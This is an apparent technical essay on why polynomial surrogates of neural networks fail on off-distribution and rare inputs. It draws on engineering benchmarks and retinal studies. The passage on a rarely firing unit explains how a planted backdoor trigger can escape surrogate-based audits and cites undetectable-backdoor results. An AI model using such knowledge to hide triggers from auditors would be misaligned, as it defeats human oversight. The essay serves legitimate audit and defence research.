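ReLU has a much better low-order fit than x³. Under a standard Gaussian its first three Hermite coefficients are 0.399, 0.5 and 0.399, which give the quadratic:

q(x) = 0.199 + 0.5x + 0.199x²

Its FVU is 3.3%. Since ReLU(x) is x/2 + |x|/2, the linear terms cancel when one subtracts the surrogate, and the error is:

ReLU(x) − q(x) = |x|/2 − 0.199 − 0.199x²

This error stays between −0.2 and 0.12 for inputs between −2.5 and 2.5. Outside that range, the x² term dominates. At x = −10 the surrogate predicts about 15, where ReLU gives 0, and at x = 10 it predicts 25 instead of 10.

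For wider inputs, the FVU is the mean squared error under a Gaussian of standard deviation s, divided by the variance of ReLU's output, 0.341s². The table gives the FVU for three surrogates, the Hermite expansions of ReLU cut off at degrees one, two and four, all with their coefficients kept from the standard Gaussian.

| Standard deviation of inputs | FVU, straight line | FVU, quadratic | FVU, quartic |
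|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73% | 12% | 5.7% |
| 1 (fitting distribution) | 27% | 3.3% | 1.4% |
| 1.5 | 32% | 9.5% | 17% |
| 2 | 38% | 30% | 195% |
| 3 | 47% | 117% | about 3,800% |

At s = 3 the quadratic's FVU exceeds 100%, so a constant would be a better surrogate. The 5% of inputs beyond ±6 account for about 70% of the squared error. The quartic is the best of the three polynomials on the fitting distribution but by far the worst at s = 2.

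A shift in the mean can be just as harmful. If the inputs keep a standard deviation of one but their mean moves from 0 to 3, the quadratic's FVU rises to about 105%. ReLU is almost exactly the line y = x on these inputs, so a refitted line would be nearly perfect. The old quadratic fails because its curvature came from fitting the corner at zero, which the new inputs rarely reach.

### The error on a rare event

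The ReLU example depends on a particular function. A bound that holds for every network and every surrogate follows from one line of algebra. Let e be the surrogate's error and let A be a set of inputs with probability p under the fitting distribution. The inputs in A can't contribute more than the whole mean squared error, so:

E[e² given A] ≤ E[e²]/p

Dividing both sides of the bound by the variance of the network's output turns the right-hand side into FVU/p. With an FVU of 5% and p = 0.0001, the mean squared error on the event can be as much as 500 times the output variance, or a typical error of about 22 standard deviations. To guarantee a mean squared error below one output variance on a one-in-ten-thousand event, an auditor would need an FVU below 0.01%.

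The bound is a special case of a standard inequality that Kalavasis, Zadik and Zampetakis (2024) take as their starting point in *Transfer Learning Beyond Bounded Density Ratios*. Under this inequality, the mean squared error under a new distribution Q is at most the error under the fitting distribution P times the largest value of the ratio Q(x)/P(x). When Q is P restricted to the event A, that largest value is 1/p. For many ordinary shifts the ratio has no upper limit, so the inequality gives no information. Two examples are a Gaussian that becomes wider and inputs that change from uniform between 0 and 1 to uniform between 1 and 2.

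Actual errors can be much smaller than the bound allows. The most extreme 0.01% of standard Gaussian inputs lie beyond ±3.89. On these inputs, the bound allows the quadratic surrogate for ReLU a mean squared error of 331 times the output variance, but the actual figure is about 7 times. The error reaches the bound only if all of it falls on these inputs.

### A unit that almost never fires

A hidden trigger produces an error of exactly this kind. Consider a unit that outputs 1 when a standard Gaussian input exceeds 4 and 0 otherwise. It fires about once in 31,600 inputs. Its first Hermite coefficients come from the Gaussian density at 4, φ(4) ≈ 0.000134:

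c₁ = φ(4) and c₂ = 4φ(4)

The best quadratic explains a variance of c₁² + c₂²/2, or about 1.6 × 10⁻⁷, which is only 0.5% of the unit's total variance of about 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. The best cubic explains 2.6%. The quadratic predicts 0.007 at x = 5, where the unit outputs 1, and 0.006 at x = −5, so its predictions are nearly the same for the input that activates the unit and for its mirror image. If a ReLU with a threshold of 4 replaces the step, the best quadratic explains 0.3% of the variance.

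The unit also barely affects a score for the whole network. Suppose a quadratic perfectly reproduces the rest of the network's output, which has variance one. The unit responds to an input independent of the others and adds 10 to the output when it fires. This jump is ten standard deviations, but it adds only 100 × 0.0000317, or about 0.003, to the variance. The surrogate's R² would be 99.7%, even though one input in 31,600 produces a completely different output.

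An estimate from data may miss even this small signal. There is about a 73% chance that the unit never fires in a sample of 10,000 random inputs, in which case no analysis of the recorded inputs and outputs can detect it. An analyst who has the weights can avoid sampling, as *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* does when it estimates rare events with cumulants. But cutting off the unit's expansion at degree two discards 99.5% of its variance, even when every coefficient is exact.

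Someone may also have planted the trigger deliberately. Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a malicious trainer can plant a backdoor that no efficient test can detect by only querying the model. Fitting a surrogate to the model's recorded outputs is one such test.

For triggers that aren't cryptographic, wider fitting inputs can help a lot. If the fitting inputs have a standard deviation of 2, the threshold of 4 is only two standard deviations out, the unit fires on 2.3% of inputs, and a quadratic captures 39% of its variance. Fakhrizadeh Esfahani and colleagues use a related method on physical systems. They vary the mean and width of the test signal, refit the linear model each time, and infer the system's structure from the changes. For example, a shift in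 the model's resonant frequencies points to nonlinear feedback. An auditor could similarly refit a surrogate at several widths and look for coefficients that change unexpectedly. However, wider fits are less accurate on typical inputs. The method also requires realistic inputs that lie far enough out in the right direction, and the auditor may not know which of the 768 directions that is.

### When the error is itself a polynomial

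The 1/p bound holds for any error, even one concentrated in a narrow spike. If the error is a low-degree polynomial, being large somewhere means it is also fairly large over a wide region, which limits how much of the total error a rare event can contain.

The mathematical name for this property is hypercontractivity. Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift*, define it as a limit on the higher even powers of a polynomial in terms of its mean square. The limit applies to several common families of distributions, including all those whose density has a concave logarithm. For a polynomial e of degree d in independent standard Gaussian inputs, the fourth power satisfies:

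E[e⁴] ≤ 9ᵈ (E[e²])²

Let I equal one on the event A and zero elsewhere. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, which bounds the average of a product, then gives:

E[e² I] ≤ √E[e⁴] × √p ≤ 3ᵈ E[e²] √p

Dividing by p shows that the mean squared error on the event is at most 3ᵈ E[e²]/√p. In the earlier example, with an FVU of 5%, p = 0.0001 and d = 2, this bound is 9 × 0.05/0.01, or 45 output variances instead of 500. The same argument with the eighth power of the error lowers the bound to 24.5 output variances. For an error proportional to x² − 1, the actual mean squared error on the most extreme 0.01% of inputs is about 6.5 output variances. The bound doesn't depend on the number of inputs, which makes it attractive for wide networks.

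The fourth-power bound quickly loses its advantage as the degree rises. It gives 405 at degree four and 1,215 at degree five, the latter worse than the bound of 500 that holds without any assumption.

The assumption that the error is a polynomial is a bigger problem. It holds only if the network is itself a polynomial, as when every activation function is quadratic. It fails for ReLU and GELU networks and for components such as the saturator. When the rare-threshold unit fires, the squared error of its quadratic surrogate is more than 30,000 times the average, well above the factor of about 1,600 that the fourth-power bound for degree two would allow. Hypercontractivity can therefore rule out a hidden trigger only if the auditor already knows that the network is a low-degree polynomial.

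Kalavasis and colleagues prove a stronger result for this polynomial case, one that covers shifts to a new distribution. If the system and the surrogate both have degree d, and the new distribution Q is Gaussian or has another density with a concave logarithm, then:

error under Q ≤ C × (largest value of P(x)/Q(x))²ᵈ × error under P

Both errors are mean squared errors, and C depends only on d. The ratio P/Q is the inverse of the one in the standard inequality, so Q may put a lot of probability where P has almost none. When a single Gaussian input widens by a factor of s, the largest value of P/Q is s. The error of a quadratic surrogate for a quadratic or linear system then grows by at most a constant times s⁴, whereas the standard inequality gives no limit. Applying the theorem twice, through an intermediate distribution that covers both P and Q, gives a finite bound even when the ranges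 of P and Q don't overlap.

The guarantee weakens with many inputs, because the ratio becomes sⁿ for n inputs. The actual error can also grow quickly. Suppose the error is proportional to a 768-number vector's squared length minus the average squared length before the inputs change. Increasing every input's standard deviation by 10% then multiplies the mean squared error by about 18, because each input's change raises the average squared length. GPT-2's normalization prevents this particular shift by fixing the vector's length, but the activations can still spread out along some directions and shrink along others.

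The theorem doesn't hold for discrete inputs. Kalavasis and colleagues give a counterexample with inputs of −1 or 1. Suppose the surrogate's error is x₁ + 1, where x₁ is the first input, and x₁ is always −1 in the fitting data. The error is then 0 on all of that data but 2 whenever x₁ is 1. A feature that marks the presence of an unusual word could behave this way in a language model. If the word never occurs in the fitting data, even a linear surrogate can't learn its effect from them.

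In a small experiment in the same paper, Kalavasis and colleagues trained a polynomial of degree 20 and a six-layer ReLU network on samples of sin(2πx) sin(2πy) from a small rectangle, then plotted both over a much larger square. The two agreed on the rectangle, but outside it the polynomial continued the pattern over a significant part of the new area, while the network failed completely. This result favours polynomials for learning a smooth function, but it is a bad sign for an audit, where the polynomial has to predict the network.

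### Why a higher degree is no cure

Adding terms reduces the error on the fitting distribution but leaves the surrogate less constrained everywhere else. Chebyshev polynomials show how much less. They start with T₀ = 1 and T₁ = x, and each later one follows from the two before it:

Tₙ₊₁(x) = 2x Tₙ(x) − Tₙ₋₁(x)

The Chebyshev polynomials all stay between −1 and 1 on the interval from −1 to 1. Outside that interval, no polynomial of the same degree that meets this bound can grow faster.

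| Degree | Largest size on −1 to 1 | Value at x = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 7 |
| 3 | 1 | 26 |
| 4 | 1 | 97 |
| 10 | 1 | 262,087 |

Suppose two analysts each find a polynomial of degree n that stays within 0.001 of the network everywhere from −1 to 1. Their polynomials differ by at most 0.002 on that interval, so at x = 2 they can differ by up to 0.002 × Tₙ(2), which is 0.014 for quadratics and 524 for polynomials of degree 10. Two degree-10 polynomials may therefore both fit the network closely on the interval but give very different predictions at x = 2, and the analysts can't tell from data inside the interval which prediction is closer.

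A low degree makes a polynomial's predictions more stable, but it doesn't make them correct. Two quadratic fits to ReLU that nearly match each other from −1 to 1 will also roughly agree at 10, where both will be wrong. Schoukens and Ljung advise that "extrapolation of the model should be avoided at all cost" unless physical insight determines how the function continues. For a ReLU or GELU unit, the weights and activation function determine this, but a polynomial surrogate discards that information.

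Chandrasekaran and colleagues need to control the same growth in many dimensions, and their proof works only if extreme inputs become rare fast enough to outweigh it. The probability that the inputs exceed t in any given direction must fall faster than exponentially, roughly as exp(−t^(1+γ)) for some γ above zero. Gaussian inputs meet this condition, but inputs with heavier tails may not, and inputs chosen by an adversary don't follow any such law.

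### Testing for a shift

Recent theory suggests a way to check whether an old quadratic fit still applies, which is to compare the moments of the old and new inputs up to order four. These are the averages of x, x², x³ and x⁴ and, with several inputs, of products such as x₁²x₂x₃. The squared difference between two quadratics is a polynomial of degree four, so its average depends only on these moments. If they are the same under the new distribution, any two quadratics that were close on average are still close. If a standard Gaussian widens to a standard deviation of 2, the average of x² rises from 1 to 4 and that of x⁴ from 3 to 48, so even a small sample would reveal the change.

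*Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (2023) formalized this idea for classifiers. A learning algorithm receives labelled examples from the old distribution and unlabelled inputs from the new one. It must either output a classifier with low error on the new distribution or reject, and when the two distributions are the same, it must output a classifier with high probability. Chandrasekaran and colleagues extended the framework to neural networks with numerical outputs, without assuming anything about how the new inputs are distributed.

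When the old inputs are bounded, the algorithm rejects if any new input in its sample lies outside a set radius, or if it finds a combination of features whose average square is noticeably larger on the new inputs than on the old ones. When the inputs are unbounded, it compares moments up to a set order and rejects if any differ by more than a tolerance. If the test passes, the algorithm fits a polynomial by least squares and clips its predictions to the known range of the outputs, so that they can't become enormous far from the data.

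If a model passes the test, its root mean squared error on the new distribution is guaranteed to be at most the sum of the best error that any network in the chosen class achieves on the old distribution, the best combined error that a single network in the class achieves on both distributions, and a small tolerance. In an audit, the correct outputs are those of the network being audited. If that network belongs to the class, the first two terms are zero, and passing the test certifies that the surrogate is accurate on average under the new distribution. The auditor doesn't need to run the network on any of the new inputs.

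However, the guarantee requires polynomials of much higher degree than three. For networks whose activation functions have limited slope, the degree grows in proportion to k^1.5, where k is the number of units in the first hidden layer. GPT-2's smallest model has 3,072 such units per MLP, so this factor is about 170,000. The moment test also takes a lot of computation in high dimensions. Even a quadratic surrogate with 768 inputs requires comparing about 14.7 billion moments up to order four, and the general proof requires them to match more closely than any realistic sample could establish. The full certificate is therefore impractical for an MLP of this size, but a mismatch in a few moments is still a useful warning.

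Passing the test also gives little assurance about a single rare input, because the certificate concerns an average. Suppose one new input in 100,000 equals 5 and the rest are standard Gaussian. The average of x⁴ rises by 0.006, while random variation in a sample of 100,000 is about 0.03, so a comparison of moments would miss the rare input. The radius check is more useful because an auditor can apply it to each input separately and reject the surrogate's prediction for any that lie outside the range of the fit.

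## Tests on engineered systems

System identification is the branch of engineering that builds models of a system from recordings of its inputs and outputs. Engineers in this field have compared many kinds of model on shared test data, some of which includes inputs larger than any in the fitting data. A model's accuracy on those inputs depends largely on whether its formula follows the same trend as the system beyond the range of the fitting data.

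Schoukens and Ljung explain why structural model error often matters more than measurement noise in this work. A linear model with two inputs is a flat plane that a few measurements determine everywhere, whereas a nonlinear model is a curved surface, and measurements on one part of it don't determine the rest. The surface can also be too complicated for any practical family of formulas to contain it. One of their examples is a fighter aircraft's wing with a missile bolted to it. Friction and gaps in the joint change the wing's resonance frequency and damping as the vibration gets stronger, so no single linear model is right at every vibration level.

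They therefore advise engineers to run the experiment over the input frequencies and amplitudes expected in use, and to validate the model over the same range. They accept extrapolation only when there is physical insight into how the surface continues. An engineer can also weight the fit to reduce the error in a region of interest, though this increases errors elsewhere. An auditor could use such weights to emphasise unusual inputs, if the data contain some.

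Schoukens and Ljung also distinguish prediction from simulation. In one-step prediction, the model receives the measured output at every step and forecasts the next one. In simulation it receives only the inputs and has to build on its own earlier results, which is harder and can make the model unstable. Floren and Swevers (2026), in *A guided residual search for nonlinear state-space identification*, calculate the worst case. If each step adds an error of at most ε and can magnify an existing error by a factor of up to L, with L above one, then the error after n steps can reach:

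ε (Lⁿ − 1)/(L − 1)

With ε = 0.001 and L = 1.1, this is about 138 after 100 steps. Floren and Swevers saw a similar effect while training a neural network as part of a model of an F-16's vibrations. The network's training error fell steadily, but the simulations quickly got worse. The tests described below all use simulation.

### The Silverbox

The Silverbox is an electronic circuit that behaves like a mass on a spring, with voltages in place of force and displacement. Noël and Schoukens (2018), in *Grey-box State-space Identification of Nonlinear Mechanical Vibrations*, give its equation as:

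M y″ + C y′ + K y + c₁y² + c₂y³ = u

Here u is the input, y is the output, and M, C and K are constants for mass, damping and stiffness. Noël and Schoukens estimated c₁ at about −0.26 and c₂ at about 4, so the spring's nonlinearity is mainly cubic and slightly asymmetric.

The fitting data are the circuit's responses to multisines, which are sums of sine waves with random phases. The main test signal is 40,000 samples of Gaussian noise whose amplitude grows steadily until it exceeds the range of the fitting data. Engineers call this signal the arrowhead because of its shape on a plot.

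Most of the competing models are state-space models, which keep a few internal numbers, called the state, and update them at each step from the old state and the new input. In a polynomial state-space model, the update formula is a polynomial. Johan Paduart and colleagues published one for the Silverbox in 2010, with two state variables, terms up to degree three and 37 coefficients. Its root mean square error over the whole arrowhead is 0.26 millivolts (mV).

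Floren and Swevers compared this result with two neural models. Their own, which uses 15 ReLU units for the nonlinear part, had an average error of 1.13 mV. The other, from *Nonlinear state-space identification using deep encoder networks* (Beintema, Toth and Schoukens, 2020), had an error of 1.40 mV. Without the extrapolated part of the test, the errors fall to 0.31 and 0.32 mV, so that part accounts for more than 90% of each model's squared error.

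Floren and Swevers attribute the polynomial's advantage to its degree, which matches the circuit's cubic spring. A cubic coefficient fitted to data at moderate amplitudes also gives the right force at larger ones. A ReLU network eventually continues as a straight line in any direction, and so does the network Beintema and colleagues used, which has tanh units and a linear bypass. Both therefore diverge from a cubic when the inputs are large enough.

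Other published results show that a polynomial form is not enough by itself for accurate extrapolation. *Baseline Results for Selected Nonlinear System Identification Benchmarks* (Champneys, Beintema and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of a polynomial that calculates each output from ten earlier outputs and ten inputs. It includes powers of each variable but no products of different variables. Its error roughly quadrupled when the test data included the extrapolated part, while the error of a Gaussian process, a flexible non-polynomial statistical model, slightly more than doubled. *Structured state-space models are deep Wiener models* (Bonassi, Andersson and colleagues, 2023) lists a much larger increase for an LSTM, a type of recurrent neural network.

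| Model | Error without extrapolation (mV) | Error on whole arrowhead (mV) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial state-space, degree three | not reported | 0.26 | Floren and Swevers |
| Neural, ReLU units | 0.31 | 1.13 | Floren and Swevers |
| Neural, tanh units | 0.32 | 1.40 | Beintema and colleagues |
| Gaussian process | 0.26 | 0.60 | Champneys and colleagues |
| Polynomial without cross terms | 0.57 | 2.25 | Champneys and colleagues |
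| LSTM | 0.31 (first 25,000 samples) | 4.0 | Bonassi and colleagues |
| Linear state-space | 6.58 | 14.4 | Champneys and colleagues |

Even a model based on the circuit's own equation can lose accuracy when it extrapolates. Noël and Schoukens fitted a "grey-box" model, which combines known physics with fitted coefficients. It had only 13 coefficients, but its test error was slightly larger than that of Paduart's polynomial because it was less accurate in the extrapolated part of the test.

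### Systems with a different form

The Silverbox suits cubic models, but a different circuit could have suited another kind. For this reason, Schoukens, Suykens and Ljung deliberately left extrapolation out of the test in *Wiener-Hammerstein Benchmark* (2009). They argued that one can always construct a system that behaves badly for one model class but perfectly matches another's extrapolation.

Their circuit has a nonlinear stage built around a diode, between two linear filters. The test data come from the same recording as the fitting data. Beintema and colleagues list an error of 0.241 mV for their neural model and 0.42 mV for a polynomial state-space model. This reverses the ranking from the Silverbox, even though the test involves no deliberate extrapolation.

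The Bouc-Wen benchmark is a simulated mass on a spring with hysteresis, which a single Volterra series can't represent. A polynomial state-space model can at least approximate it, because its state gives it a memory. The difficulty is the formula for the hysteretic force z:

z′ = αy′ − β(γ|y′|z + δy′|z|)

The Greek letters are constants, and y′ is the speed of the mass. Noël, Esfahani and colleagues (2016) point out in *A nonlinear state-space approach to hysteresis identification* that an exact polynomial for the absolute values would need infinitely many terms. The same is true of ReLU, which equals x/2 + |x|/2.

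Noël and colleagues fitted models to multisines with a root mean square (RMS) force of 50 newtons (N). On new data of the same kind, where the RMS output was 0.66 mm, a linear model had an error of 0.15 mm. A model with terms of degree three, five and seven reduced this to about 0.01 mm, an FVU of roughly 0.03%. A neural model can be even more accurate on this benchmark. *Improved Initialization of State-Space Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) reports an error of 7.14 × 10⁻⁶ on multisine test data, compared with 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ for an earlier model.

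Noël and colleagues then tested polynomial models on sine waves that swept slowly from 20 to 50 Hz, with amplitudes from 5 to 100 N. The most complex model, with terms up to degree seven, had an error of 0.7% at around 40 N, but its output became unbounded above 65 N. The model with terms up to degree five failed in the same way above 85 N. The two simplest models, of degree two and three, were less accurate at 40 N, but their output stayed bounded.

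The 65 N limit is surprisingly low, since a sine wave of that amplitude has an RMS force of 46 N, slightly less than that of the signal used for fitting. The slow sweep probably stays near the system's resonance long enough for the vibration to build up, so the state leaves the fitted range even though the input looks moderate. An auditor could face a similar problem, because an ordinary-looking prompt might still produce unusual activations deep inside a network.

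Simulated beams give a more direct comparison between models whose form matches the system and models whose form doesn't. In *Numerical Assessment of Polynomial Nonlinear State-Space and Nonlinear-Mode Models*, Balaji, Lian and colleagues (2020) fitted third-degree models to three beams whose exact equations they knew. For the first beam, which has a cubic stiffness, a model fitted to displacements below 0.05 mm was very accurate near resonance, where displacements exceeded 1 mm, more than 20 times the fitted range.

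This success depended on the data as well as the model's form. When Balaji and colleagues fitted the same kind of model to displacements below 0.001 mm, it was only moderately accurate, because the cubic force had hardly affected the data. A fit at the highest level failed because the beam's motion had become chaotic. Even good coefficients then gave a large error, so the fitting algorithm couldn't distinguish them from bad ones.

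The second beam has a friction contact that sticks during weak vibration and slides during strong vibration. A model fitted to weak vibration reproduced the sticking behaviour even under strong vibration, and a model fitted to strong vibration mainly reflected sliding. A model fitted to intermediate vibration was excellent at the three lowest force levels tested, but Balaji and colleagues could not find a continuous response curve for it at the highest level.

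The third beam touches a spring only after moving 1 mm, so the spring's force is proportional to ReLU(x − 1 mm). For systems with non-polynomial nonlinearities, Balaji and colleagues conclude that polynomial state-space models are highly accurate "only in a rather limited range of vibration levels".

### A saturating amplifier

Telecommunications engineers push power amplifiers into their nonlinear range to make them more efficient, as Schoukens and Ljung mention. An amplifier's output levels off when the input is too large, so the saturator described earlier, with its limits at −1 and 1, can serve as an idealised amplifier.

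For Gaussian inputs with a standard deviation of 0.5, about 4.6% of inputs reach the limits, and the best cubic is:

1.06x − 0.144x³

The cubic fits very well at this power, but quickly fails when the power rises and the coefficients stay the same:

| Standard deviation of inputs | Input power relative to the fit | FVU of the cubic |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (fitting distribution) | 1 | 0.18% |
| 1 | 4 | 7.3% |
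| 1.5 | 9 | 193% |

The negative cubic term approximates the levelling off near 1, but further out it makes the prediction fall and eventually turn negative. At x = 3 the cubic gives −0.70, while the saturator gives 1. Real amplifiers level off more gradually, so the exact figures would differ.

A change in bandwidth causes problems even for a linear model. Suppose the fitting signal changes so slowly that u(t) and u(t−1) are almost equal. A model that outputs u(t) and one that outputs the average of u(t) and u(t−1) then fit the data almost equally well. If a faster signal alternates between 1 and −1, the first model's output also alternates, but the second model's output is always zero.

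### A beam at six levels of vibration

In *An investigation into model extrapolation and stability*, Anastasio, Marchesiello and colleagues (2023) tested extrapolation on a real structure, a 400 mm metal beam with repelling magnets at its tip. They shook the beam with random vibration at six levels, each roughly 70% stronger than the one before. At each level, they fitted a linear model and a polynomial state-space model to the first 100 seconds of data and tested both on the last 20 seconds. Errors are percentages of the output's RMS.

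| Level | Input (N RMS) | Highest power in polynomial | Error, polynomial | Error, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 3 | 7.5% | 8.5% |
| 2 | 0.13 | 3 | 2.3% | 13.5% |
| 3 | 0.23 | 5 | 2.1% | 25.5% |
| 4 | 0.38 | 5 | 4.2% | 48.0% |
| 5 | 0.64 | 7 | 7.4% | 59.3% |
| 6 | 1.16 | 7 | 22.7% | 65.8% |

Anastasio and colleagues then tested each model at the other five levels. The linear model from level 3 had an error of 64.4% at level 4 and 51.5% at level 2, so it also failed on weaker vibration. The polynomial models generally did better than the linear ones, but their errors tended to increase at higher levels, and some simulations did not converge.

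One failure occurred when Anastasio and colleagues applied the level 3 model at level 5, where the input is 2.8 times stronger. They trace this instability to the high powers in the polynomial. For example, if the coefficient of the highest odd power is negative, the predicted force at large displacements pushes the beam further from its resting position, when a spring should pull it back.

The true system can also change outside the fitted range. Even a model fitted at level 6 performed poorly at that level, and Anastasio and colleagues suggest that large movements had introduced new effects that their polynomials could not describe. An auditor, too, has to consider both that the surrogate's formula may give wrong predictions on unusual inputs and that the network may use a different mechanism for them.

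A simulation in the same paper tests the second concern on its own, using two connected masses and a mechanical stop 2 mm from the second mass. Anastasio and colleagues gave their model the right kind of terms, which are zero before contact and add a linear and a cubic force afterwards. At the lowest level of vibration, the second mass never reached the stop, so the data contained no information about the contact force, and the model had very large errors at every higher level. At levels of 2 N and above, where the mass did hit the stop, the average error in the cubic coefficient was about 2% or less.

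Short extrapolations can still be useful. Floren and Swevers fitted their F-16 model at an RMS force of 73.6 N and tested it at 85.7 N, 16% higher. The errors at three sensors were 9% to 13%, compared with 12% to 21% for a linear model. This test gives little information about inputs several times larger.

### Which parts of a network are close to polynomial

These engineering studies don't cover transformers, so applying their results to networks is an inference. Some parts of a transformer are exactly polynomial. Matrix multiplications have degree one. In an attention layer, which lets each token draw information from others, the score for a pair of tokens is a product of two linear functions of the layer's inputs, so it is exactly quadratic. Bilinear layers, a variant of the MLP without an activation function, are also quadratic. A quadratic surrogate can therefore match the form of these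 parts, as the cubic model matches the form of the Silverbox. If the data determine its coefficients accurately, the surrogate remains accurate for inputs of any size.

Activation functions don't have this property. ReLU and GELU straighten out for large inputs, so they resemble the contact beam more than the Silverbox.

Softmax, which converts attention scores into positive weights that add up to one, behaves more like the saturating amplifier. With two scores that differ by d, the weight of the higher one is:

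1/(1 + exp(−d))

The third-order Taylor expansion of the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−d)) at zero is 1/2 + d/4 − d³/48. At d = 6 the expansion gives a weight of −2.5, although the true weight is 0.998 and the logistic function is never negative.

Normalisation is also incompatible with a polynomial form, because it divides a vector by a measure of the vector's own size. Doubling the vector leaves the output unchanged, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Doubling the input to a quadratic surrogate multiplies its second-degree terms by four. A surrogate that covers both normalisation and an MLP therefore has to imitate a function that doesn't grow when its input is scaled up.

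One option is to keep such parts exact and approximate only the rest, as grey-box modellers do. Champneys and colleagues observe that the most successful models combine physical insight with data. On a benchmark with two water tanks, a model that combined the tanks' physics with a Gaussian process had an error of 0.191 volts, compared with 0.396 for the best of their ten general-purpose baselines. An auditor with access to the weights knows more than these engineers usually do, because the auditor has the exact formula for every component. But each part that stays exact makes averages and probabilities harder to calculate, and the polynomial was used to make those calculations easier.

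The weights can also help an auditor who uses a polynomial. In the two-mass simulation, data from the weakest vibration did not reveal the contact force. In a ReLU network, the auditor can record the input to each unit and list the units that never became active on the fitting data. A surrogate fitted to those data contains no information about what these units do when they switch on.

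## Tests on sensory neurons

Physiologists have applied Wiener's method to living neurons since the early 1970s. In vision research they usually fitted their models to responses to white noise, a flickering pattern in which each patch changes brightness independently of the others. Animals almost never see anything like it, so researchers later asked whether the models also predicted responses to natural scenes. Their experiments indirectly test how surrogates behave on off-distribution inputs.

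### White noise in the catfish retina

In the retina, light-sensitive cells pass signals through layers of other neurons to the ganglion cells, whose fibres form the optic nerve. In 1972 Panos Marmarelis and Ken-Ichi Naka reported an experiment in which they passed randomly varying current into a catfish's horizontal cells, which lie early in this pathway, and recorded the resulting spikes (brief electrical pulses) in ganglion cells. Their model predicted the ganglion cells' firing with reasonable accuracy.

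In a thesis on the same retina, Marmarelis (1972) found Wiener's own procedure impractical and used cross-correlation instead. The thesis also lists conditions for the method to work, including that the system does not change over time and that a few kernels are enough to describe it.

If a cell's first-order kernel is positive for light 50 milliseconds ago and negative for light 100 milliseconds ago, the cell responds to brightening. The second-order kernel is important for ON-OFF cells, which fire both when the light brightens and when it dims. If the two changes have equal effects, the first-order kernel is zero, and an experimenter who measured only that kernel would conclude that the cell does not respond to light.

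Palm and Pöpel date the boom in white-noise experiments to the catfish work. They add that Lee and Schetzen's cross-correlation method was fairly easy to run on widely available computers, so many more experimenters could use the theory. Their examples include studies of fly vision, insect mechanoreceptors and the growth of a fungus in response to light.

### Why enthusiasm faded

Palm and Poggio (1977) wrote in *Wiener-like system identification in physiology* that biological applications had revealed several limitations, which they traced to mathematical problems inherent in the method. Chichilnisky (2001) writes that Wiener kernels are also hard to use in practice, because they require large data sets and because high-order kernels are difficult to interpret.

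For a patch of 15 × 15 pixels and a memory of 30 frames, the first-order kernel has 6,750 weights to estimate and the second-order kernel has about 22.8 million distinct ones, but an hour of recording at 85 frames per second supplies only 306,000 frames. Franz and Schölkopf (2004), in *Implicit estimation of Wiener series*, conclude that such problems rule out cross-correlation for high-dimensional, strongly nonlinear systems.

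Many physiologists therefore keep only a linear filter k and apply a fixed curve f, such as a threshold, to its output. This is the linear-nonlinear (LN) model:

firing rate = f(Σᵢ k(i) x(i))

Here x(i) is the brightness of one pixel at one past moment. David and Gallant (2005) explain in *Predicting neuronal responses during natural vision* that when the stimulus is Gaussian, the curve affects only the scale of the filter that cross-correlation recovers, so experimenters can measure the filter without knowing the curve. The transfer tests below compare LN models and neural networks. None uses a full second-order Wiener model, so they are only indirect evidence about polynomials.

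### From white noise to natural scenes

Natural scenes often contain large areas of similar brightness, which are extremely rare in white noise. If 225 squares are each black or white at random, all are white in about one frame in 5 × 10⁶⁷.

In *Spatial Adaptation of Primate Retinal Ganglion Cells Between Artificial and Natural Stimuli* (2026), Vystrčilová, Sridhar and colleagues tested 172 ganglion cells from two marmoset retinas. For each cell, they fitted one LN model to responses to white noise and another to responses to naturalistic movies with simulated eye movements. To test transfer, they kept a model's spatial filter, which sets the weight of each pixel, fixed and refitted the timing and output curve to the other stimulus. They scored the models by the correlation between predicted and recorded firing on held-out segments.

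| Cell type (number of cells) | White-noise test, own filter | Drop with movie filter | Movie test, own filter | Drop with white-noise filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OFF midget (51) | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.73 | 0.05 |
| OFF parasol (69) | 0.69 | 0.12 | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| ON parasol (36) | 0.62 | 0.08 | 0.83 | 0.08 |
| Large OFF (16) | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.48 | 0.02 |

The white-noise filters did almost as well on movies as filters fitted to the movies. Vystrčilová and colleagues note that this gap is smaller than the one Heitman and colleagues reported for primate retina in 2016. But the gap would probably have been larger with no refitting. Coarse brightness patterns account for most of the variation in the movies, whereas the two sets of filters differ more in how they respond to fine detail. A model can therefore get the fine detail wrong and still have a high correlation, much as a surrogate can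 have a low FVU and still fail on rare inputs.

McIntosh, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Models of the Retinal Response to Natural Scenes*, tested whole models on a type of stimulus they had not been trained on. They recorded tiger salamander ganglion cells during white noise and during natural images jittered to imitate eye movements. They compared a three-layer convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the image, with LN models and generalized linear models (GLMs), which also use the cell's own recent spikes. Among the models trained on white noise, the network had the highest correlation with responses to natural scenes. The simpler models had about 4,000 parameters and the network about 150,000, so having fewer parameters did not make the simpler models generalize better to the new inputs.

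The GLMs did particularly badly. McIntosh and colleagues think this is probably because their exponential output curve produces pathological firing rates when the average brightness changes. If a brighter scene raises the filter's output by 3, the predicted rate is multiplied by about 20, and if it raises the output by 6, by about 400. High-degree polynomials similarly give extreme predictions outside their fitted range.

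### Responses that white noise never reveals

A correlation averages over many stimuli, so it can be high even when a model completely misses one kind of response. Maheswaranathan, McIntosh and colleagues (2023) looked for such gaps in *Interpreting the retinal neural code for natural scenes*. They trained three-layer networks on 50 minutes of salamander retinal responses to either natural images or white noise, then presented the networks with artificial stimuli known to produce distinctive responses in real retinas.

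One of these is the omitted-stimulus response. If a regularly flashing light skips a flash, ganglion cells respond strongly at about the time the flash should have come. Networks trained on natural images reproduced this effect over a range of flash frequencies, even though the images contained no periodic patterns. Networks trained on white noise didn't reproduce it.

Maheswaranathan and colleagues then calculated how much each type of first-layer unit contributed to the output and compared the patterns of contributions across stimuli. These patterns help explain which responses the white-noise networks missed.

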